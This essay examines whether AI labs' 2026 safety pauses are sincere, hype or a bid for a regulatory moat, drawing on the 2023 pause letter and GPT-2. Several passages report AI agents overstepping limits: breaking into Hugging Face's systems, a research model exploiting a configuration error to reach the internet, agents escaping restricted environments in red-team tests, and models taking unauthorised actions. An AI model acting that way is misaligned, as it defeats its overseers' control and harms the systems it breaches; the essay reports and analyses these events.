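# Would an AI Lab's Safety Pause Be Dismissed as Hype or a Regulatory Moat?

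## What an AI lab can pause, and what labs have paused so far

In a safety pause, an artificial intelligence (AI) company temporarily stops some part of its work and gives the dangers of that work as the reason. The companies concerned are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), announced several pauses in 2026. For years critics have dismissed the labs' warnings about their own technology as advertising, or as a bid for rules that would shut out competitors. A pause might seem a better reply than another warning because the lab gives something up, though how much depends on which part of its work it stops.

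None of the 2026 pauses halted a whole company. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as holding back some releases, and OpenAI as also pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". The labs preferred the word "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), which announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, chief executive Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He meant development as a whole, and a delay to one training run is still a pause of that run.

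### The stages of a lab's work

A large language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the lab feeds the network a huge body of data and gradually adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, so a lab that doubts its security has a reason to fix it before starting the run.

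Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Many newer models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running code and using software tools, and they practise in training environments, closed-off computer systems that imitate real ones. The risk is more immediate than in pretraining because a model that can run code may find a way out of its environment during training. Tests of a model's hacking skill carry the same risk. A lab can also run RL repeatedly on one base model, so it can keep improving its existing models while it postpones pretraining.

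Staff then use the model inside the company, often well before customers do. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May, so giving staff a new model speeds up work on the next one. A lab can stop this internal use alone, as OpenAI did in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company let a few staff use a model built for long-running tasks, then cut off access after seeing kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. Anthropic has since adopted a narrower limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

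General release, which makes a model available to all customers, is the last stage. A lab can instead give access only to selected partners, or keep the model internal and continue development as before. For example, Anthropic said in August that it had no plan to release an internal model called "Model 2", apparently stronger than anything it sold, and that it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

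A lab that pauses one of these stages can keep the others running and recover part of the lost time there. In a footnote quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which will make up "some (but far from all)" of what is lost to the delay. A lab can even pause one stage during a year in which its overall development speeds up. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside this autumn and estimated that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

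The idea of a partial pause is older than these cases. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that a developer whose model fails pause certain research and development activities. That developer would notify the others, who would pause related activities too, and nobody would resume until the model met set safety thresholds. In the 2026 pauses, each company acted on its own rather than as part of a coordinated pause, and the reasons it gave concerned its own models and security.

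### The pauses of 2026

The year's first case concerned the general release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A data leak revealed the model in March. Fortune's *Anthropic says testing Mythos powerful new AI model after data leak* (2026) quoted a draft announcement in which the company proposed giving organisations early access so they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar tools. By April Anthropic had publicly declared the model too risky for general release, the first time it had said this of a model. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, wrote that the company was reportedly preparing a share listing and that its unusual stance "could pay off in the long run".

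Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to the company, reports the post. Anyone could check that Mythos was not on general sale in April, but the February start date comes from Amodei himself.

OpenAI's pauses began after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI said it immediately paused inference (running trained models) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a narrower way to run code fairly quickly, then decided what else could resume, one workload at a time.

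On 18 August the company disclosed a larger pause. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI argued that its monitoring, security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend) had to stay ahead of the growing risks of developing models internally, according to the statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

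The same announcement introduced a standing rule for much shorter pauses. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they must halt the training run or evaluation that triggered it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the rule covers all RL and evaluations with tools for models above a set capability. These halts could be frequent and brief, and OpenAI would have little reason to announce them.

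Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that over the summer it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traced the decision to two incidents reported in late July, in one of which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On 19 August, Axios had reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and was over by the end of the month, it was very probably under way that day, and Axios' readers could not have known.

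OpenAI paused work again in September, this time more widely, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training, evaluation and any inference with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

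During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. So even a pause on running the most capable models allowed OpenAI to test its defences with agents.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. No outside organisation vouched for the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that both said they had not verified the fixes.

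While that pause was still in force, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept within the limits of what its users had authorised. This decision concerned the model's release and was separate from the halt to training, although the two came within days of each other.

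On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new frontier model, which it attributed to the need to protect the model's weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported the delay the same day. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and added improving alignment as a second reason.

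He also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, during the same period, the company also worked on tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

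The essay covered releases and internal use as well as pretraining. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improved, and had limited internal use of one model pending more tests. Yet Anthropic kept releasing updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* pointed out. The most recent, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Either Anthropic does not count an update to an existing line as a new frontier model, or the hold began after that date.

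| Pause | What stopped | What went on | Stated reason | Length | Who outside confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | General release | Early access for selected organisations | Hackers could use the model for large-scale attacks | February to June, by Amodei's account | Anyone could see that the model was not on general sale; the start date is Anthropic's |
| OpenAI, August | RL on the latest models intended for deployment; the largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of risk, after the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Nobody named in the press accounts |
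| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Other training | Unauthorised actions by its models in tests | Several weeks | Nobody named in the press accounts |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models | Agents' attempts to break OpenAI's defences | A research model gained internet access | 11 days, to 1 October | Nobody named; METR and Redwood had not verified fixes to flaws they found earlier |
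| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | General release, planned for October | Updates to other OpenAI models | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Open-ended when reported in late September | The Wall Street Journal reported the decision |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining; general release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | Smaller-scale research; sale of existing models | Security of weights and better alignment; no incident | At least six weeks for pretraining, to January; the release hold lasts until classifiers improve | Nobody has confirmed the dates; the company disclosed the delay in its share prospectus |

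The last column has little in it because only employees could see most of these stops. Customers and rivals can notice a missing product but not a training run that starts late. Tech Trenches noted of the November delay that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day the run begins. The same is true of both of OpenAI's training pauses.

### Four explanations for a pause

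The labs' own explanation is that they sincerely believe the danger is real and accept a loss to reduce it. Amodei describes a treacherous stretch and the need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely."

Three cynical readings explain a pause by self-interest alone. On the hype reading, the talk of danger and the pause are advertising, because calling a product too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Tech Trenches supports this reading with a calendar in which the year's warnings repeatedly fall close to product launches and fundraising, though its author concedes that he cannot prove anyone timed them.

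On the moat reading, the aim of a safety pause is to win rules that leading firms can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Economists call the extra profit a firm earns from such a rule regulatory rent. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made this objection to Amodei's essay, arguing that rules suited to labs with many lawyers let incumbents shut out new competitors.

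The plateau reading is that the pause hides stalled progress, a failed training run or similar internal trouble. Citing safety would give the company a flattering excuse for having nothing new to show.

Lab employees faced such suspicions before the labs' pauses did. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the accusations they received in reply: regulatory capture (another name for the moat charge), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. A lab that stops some of its own work at least partly answers the last accusation.

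Whether it has met the others depends on an idea from economics, the costly signal. Suppose two people are selling used cars and both swear that the engine is sound. Either could say this whether or not it was true, so a buyer learns nothing from it. Then one seller offers to pay for any engine repair in the first year. The buyer now has a reason to believe that seller, because the promise is cheap for someone whose engine is good and ruinous for someone who knows that it is about to fail. A costly signal is an act that gives others evidence about the actor because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. The expense has to be greater for the insincere. If each seller burned a hundred dollars in front of the buyer, and each stood to gain the same from the sale, the buyer would still know nothing about the engines. A lab that believes its own warnings gets something it wants from six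 weeks without a training run, such as better security. A lab that thinks the danger is a fiction loses the same six weeks and gets nothing for them, unless publicity or friendly rules make up for the loss. A lab whose last run failed may lose nothing, because it had no use for the weeks.

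## Why the 2023 call for a six-month pause was read cynically

The best-known call for a safety pause came from outside the frontier labs, three years before the pauses of 2026. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. Critics made most of the accusations that labs now face over their own pauses, and enough time has passed to check them.

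### What the letter asked for, and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Labs could continue other research and keep selling existing products, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

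The pause's threshold was vague. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some limit, but it did not propose a figure.

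Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Two days later FLI claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some early signatures were false, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. FLI then began checking signatures, and its page now shows 31,810.

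Most of the prominent signatories had no AI product to sell. Roughly 55 of the first hundred names in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the early list, belong to academics. Prominent names come first, so the share may differ further down. Three of the hundred were researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and one was a head of design at Meta. Nobody listed OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer. At least three people on the list ran an AI lab or were about to: Mostaque, Connor Leahy of the start-up Conjecture, and Musk.

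### The charge of hype

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that exaggerates how powerful it is. In their AI Snake Oil post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they objected that FLI took OpenAI's claims at face value. FLI had cited OpenAI's own GPT-4 paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a model's scores on exams designed for people are poor evidence of its usefulness in real work. They were worried about misinformation from people relying too readily on AI systems that make mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. They also argued that exaggerated fears give companies an excuse to keep their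 models secret.

The other prominent objection came from Mitchell and her three co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models and the first work in the letter's reference list. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute founded by co-author Timnit Gebru, they described the letter as "fearmongering and AI hype" that distracted from present harms such as worker exploitation and data theft. They also questioned motives, describing academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

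In its answer, FLI assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many had expected, but conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this".

The critics were right that the letter talked up GPT-4, but a wish to hype GPT-4 poorly explains why people signed. It was OpenAI's product, OpenAI had not signed, and Mostaque and Leahy were praising a competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint was about whom the letter helped. Their argument did not depend on the signatories having bad motives, since a sincere warning can flatter a product just as well as a cynical one.

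### The charge of wanting time to catch up

A more personal accusation was that some signatories wanted OpenAI to stop so they could catch up. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor, made it on 30 March in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. GPT-4 was then thought to be the strongest model, so a ban on anything stronger would hold back OpenAI while everyone else could keep improving. If the drafters had really wanted to reduce the risks, he wrote, they could have set the limit much lower, which would have included the companies that needed time to catch up. He also thought six months was too short for democracies to pass the laws that FLI wanted.

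The best evidence for the accusation emerged two weeks later, when a business filing showed that Musk had founded X.AI Corporation in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. He had also bought thousands of costly processors and hired engineers, the Khaleej Times reported. The company, now known as xAI, released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, a few weeks after the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

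The requested pause would have barely constrained Musk. A company with no model could have trained for months without approaching GPT-4, the letter's threshold, so he could have complied fully and still built Grok, with less competition. His link to FLI makes this look worse, because the Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. But that gift came two years before he had an AI company to protect, so his interest in the subject was not simply a cover for xAI. FLI says its staff wrote the letter with outside experts, and that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. If so, Musk did not set the threshold, even though it suited him.

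FLI argued that six months was too short for rival countries to catch up. That is less reassuring about rival companies, some of which were much closer to OpenAI. The accusation that signatories wanted time to catch up is therefore fair in Musk's case and plausible for one or two other chief executives. It doesn't explain why several dozen professors signed, because they had no competing models.

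### The charge that extinction talk served the leading labs

Later in 2023, suspicion shifted from OpenAI's rivals to OpenAI itself. On 30 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). That month Altman also told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though "we still need them to comply with things". Fortune (2023) reported this remark alongside complaints of regulatory capture from investors such as Marc Andreessen.

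Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's former AI research team Google Brain, made the charge more bluntly in October. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He added that lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports both remarks.

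In a post on 29 October, reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who had warned of catastrophe, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun had an interest of his own, because his employer, Meta, relied on open models such as LLaMA, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted.

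This moat reading is hard to combine with the catch-up charge, because if the March letter was meant to freeze OpenAI, it was not also meant to protect it. The two accusations concern different people and documents. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the March letter, which called on their companies to stop training. Altman and Hassabis did sign the May sentence, which required nothing of any particular company. The moat reading would predict that choice, but someone who feared the technology and thought a six-month pause useless would probably have made it too. Whether the rules the labs favoured would have kept out competitors is a separate question of economics.

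### Why people signed a letter they expected to fail

No lab announced a pause in response to the letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signatories that spring, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

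They signed for other reasons. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and many wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. A few hoped to help the labs' own staff. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He suspected they had slowed down a little, but admitted nobody could know. Benjamin Kuipers, another computer scientist, doubted the companies would pause, partly because none trusted the others to do the same.

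The study is a course paper that was not peer reviewed, and it covers only signatories who chose to answer. Those with a commercial motive were unlikely to admit it to students. Still, the answers would be odd for a lobbying campaign. They also partly support the charge of hype, because the letter's most dramatic passages went beyond what many signatories believed.

Signing the letter carried little risk. A signatory's expected loss was roughly the chance that the letter would bring about a pause, multiplied by what the signatory would lose in one. The signatories themselves put that chance close to zero. A physics professor would also have lost almost nothing in a pause, and Musk would probably have gained from one. Because people could sign at little risk whether or not they believed the letter, a signature is weak evidence of either sincerity or bad faith.

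The few signatories who worked at DeepMind and Meta did take a risk by publicly asking their own employers to stop profitable work. A company could have gone further by promising to halt its own largest training run if named rivals did the same, but the letter contained no such promise.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of AI labs, few of whom had signed the 2023 letter. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 people who had signed on the day of publication worked at companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 signatories by 2 August. SmarterX lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among them. Because their bosses signed too, employees took less risk by signing than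 the few who had signed in 2023.

The employees who signed also asked for less than FLI, which had wanted the labs to stop at once. They wanted Washington's help only with building the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". No company had to slow down now, and the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, one of the signatories, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). OpenAI endorsed the statement but placed the need for it "at some point in the future" (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

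The charge that the signers wanted time to catch up is weak here, because people at the leading labs were asking for limits on their own industry. The suspicion that they wanted a regulatory moat is stronger, because they were asking a government to help build the controls. Employees who own shares could lose money in a slowdown, so their signatures carry slightly more weight than a professor's. But that loss was distant, and their competitors would have shared it. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in was better evidence of sincerity, because it stopped some of the company's own work.

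Amodei's position had changed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The 2023 models could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. The 2026 models can misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

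This reason to change one's mind does not depend on Anthropic's interests, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the letter overstated what AI could then do. It is less fair to FLI, which did say it would use the time to work on safety protocols, auditing and regulators. FLI expected that work to take longer than six months, and the work did not require dangerous models to study.

In 2023, Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a halt to training above GPT-4 would have helped it catch up. This counts against the cynical explanation that Amodei found merit in slowing down only once his company was near the front. However, he argues that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a lab that expects to lose no advantage from a slowdown reveals little about its beliefs by asking for one.

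Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that summer that the danger was already great enough for a lab to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders went further and wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg demanding a pause in AI development. Sanders had no model to stop, so he gave up as little by making his demand as FLI's signatories had by making theirs, but he could quote the companies' own promises back to them. OpenAI, for example, had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its AI reached a critical level of capability before strong safeguards were in place.

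## Testing the charge that danger talk is advertising

Sanders took the labs' warnings at face value, whereas the hype reading treats them as sales talk. That reading is right only if customers and investors pay for the power that danger implies, and if companies issue their warnings for that reason. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) summarises and then rejects the argument that an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity can surely handle a firm's paperwork. He also mentions a variant in which talk of extinction keeps AI's plagiarism and water use out of the newspapers.

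The charge that danger talk is advertising makes two claims, that warnings bring in money and that labs issue them for that reason, and each needs different evidence. Whether a warning brings in money depends on the kind of danger. Companies with software to protect will want a model that is dangerous because it can find flaws in software, but a warning that a model ignores instructions describes a fault. OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, that the model did not reliably keep within its authorised limits, would put off most buyers.

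### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text it is given. It published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, but headlines called the model "too dangerous to release", and the phrase stuck. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while making its results harder to reproduce.

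OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution might have prevented misuse, but two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full-size model in August, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. Machine-written text did become a nuisance some years later, with much better models. OpenAI had identified a real kind of misuse but overestimated how soon a model would be good enough for it.

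The charge of hype only partly fits OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI was a non-profit with no customers to impress, but it did need investors. It set up a for-profit arm that March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. It is hard to say whether the fuss over GPT-2 helped attract that money, since Microsoft's engineers could judge the research for themselves.

Tech Trenches points out that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2 and treats the episode as the first instance of a message he has repeated ever since.

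### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026, for fear of what attackers would do with it, critics compared the decision to the withholding of GPT-2. Much the same ability made the model both dangerous and useful, since a bank with badly written software has every reason to want a program that finds its security flaws. The organisations that received early access were also likely customers, so the restriction could well have worked as marketing. But a false claim about the model's abilities would have been hard to sustain, because those organisations could run it on their own code and check whether the flaws it reported were real.

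Later events supported the claim about capability. *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (finanzen.ch, 2026) reports that by the end of November, companies had spent months urgently closing security holes found with the help of AI, some of which had been in widely used programs for decades. The fear that criminals or hostile states would use Mythos for large attacks is harder to check, because if Anthropic kept the model from them, the attacks would not have happened whether or not the fear was justified. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, so the restriction did not hold perfectly. That is embarrassing for the company's security, but we can learn little from it about the danger without knowing what the group did with the model.

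OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, saying that people would misuse it, and the maker of Mythos gave the same reason for withholding its model in 2026. GPT-2 turned out to be too weak for the misuse OpenAI had in mind, but Mythos had the skill its maker described.

### The warnings before Anthropic's share listing

The charge of hype looks most plausible in the months before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, on 19 November 2026. The company filed confidentially for the sale on 1 June, and three days later its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, about the possibility of AI systems improving themselves. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared on 12 September, ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. The Tech Trenches calendar shows this pattern.

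Some warnings would fall close to commercial events by chance. The critic's calendar has five such events between 1 June and 30 November: the confidential filing, the release of Opus 5.5, the public filing on 26 October, the model updates of 9 November and the listing. Of those 183 days, 82 are within eleven days of at least one event. A warning published on a random day would have had about a 45% chance of falling that close to an event, and three such warnings would all have done so about one time in eleven. That is mild evidence for the charge, and it looks stronger than it should because eleven days is the shortest limit that includes all three warnings.

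Anthropic repeated some of its warnings in its share prospectus, where they look less like advertising. In the risk section, it told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. But lawyers list many possible dangers in such sections to protect the company from lawsuits, so the passage is also weak evidence of candour.

The warnings did not scare buyers off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. It had just announced quarterly revenue about twelve times that of a year earlier, which is reason enough for buyers to pay more.

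### Alexander's three replies

Alexander published his case against the cynics on 15 October, between Amodei's two essays. He argues that experts with no stake in the labs are as worried as the people who run them, that those leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that talking about danger as a advertising ploy would be foolish.

To show what experts think, he relies on a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and a list of people who left the labs to warn the public.

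The survey refutes one simple form of the charge, that only people selling AI claim to fear it. It does not establish Alexander's stronger claim that staff at AI companies are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, which would require a matching survey of staff. The line between insiders and outsiders is also less clear than he acknowledges. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, notes that many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and accept free access to the companies' models.

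The best witnesses against the charge are people who risked their own money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions as well. Neither man had anything to gain from making OpenAI or Anthropic look powerful. Still, a company might publicise a well-founded fear for commercial reasons. Worried professors make its warnings more believable, which would also help if the company were using those warnings as marketing.

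Alexander's evidence about Amodei's history is strong. In a 62-page record dated 27 October 2013, Amodei debates AI risk strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superhuman AI. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared a race in which labs would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He proposed something similar in September 2026.

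The same year, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that the labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. According to Hedley, whom Alexander quotes from the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If talk of danger had been an obvious way to raise money, one might expect Brockman to have seen its appeal.

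All this makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude, but it tells us less about whether a given warning is accurate. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. A person like that will sometimes sincerely raise a false alarm, and GPT-2 may have been one. His history also cannot explain why a company chose a particular week to voice a belief its founder had held for thirteen years, or why it gave that belief as much emphasis as it did.

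Alexander's remaining reply is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". He has a point, since warnings bring demands from senators and make customers worry about liability, and a company that only wanted to look capable could publish its test scores instead. But the record share sale shows that a company can spend a year describing its technology as a possible catastrophe and still find buyers for its shares. The warnings may have hurt Anthropic, but they did not ruin it, so a cynical executive could have thought them worth the risk without being stupid.

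The replies address a conspiracy that the more sensible critics do not allege. Olson reports that the day after Amodei's September essay, the technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker meant the proposed rules, so his remark mainly concerns the charge that safety talk serves as a regulatory moat, but it applies to warnings as well. An executive who honestly believes his product is dangerous may find that saying so attracts talented staff, cautious customers and press attention. He then has no reason to stop, and outsiders cannot tell from his words alone whether he is sincere.

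### Do warnings sell?

Anthropic's revenue growth offers only superficial support for the view that its danger talk is advertising. Revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an analysis on the German investment site aktiencheck.de. The company called Mythos too dangerous to release in the second quarter, but for most of that quarter customers could not buy it and were paying for other Claude models. The figures therefore don't show whether any of the growth came from the Mythos announcement rather than from the usefulness of the models on sale.

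An experiment could test whether warnings about a model's dangers work as advertising. Researchers would show corporate buyers the same test scores and price for an unnamed model, and tell one randomly chosen group that its maker had delayed the release because attackers might misuse it. If that group offered to pay more than the others, the warning would have raised the model's perceived value. A third group could read that the maker had delayed the model because it disobeyed users, which would test whether any alarming statement raises perceived value or only those that imply the model is capable.

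Share prices offer a quicker but worse test, and people have read a lot into two days in the autumn of 2026.

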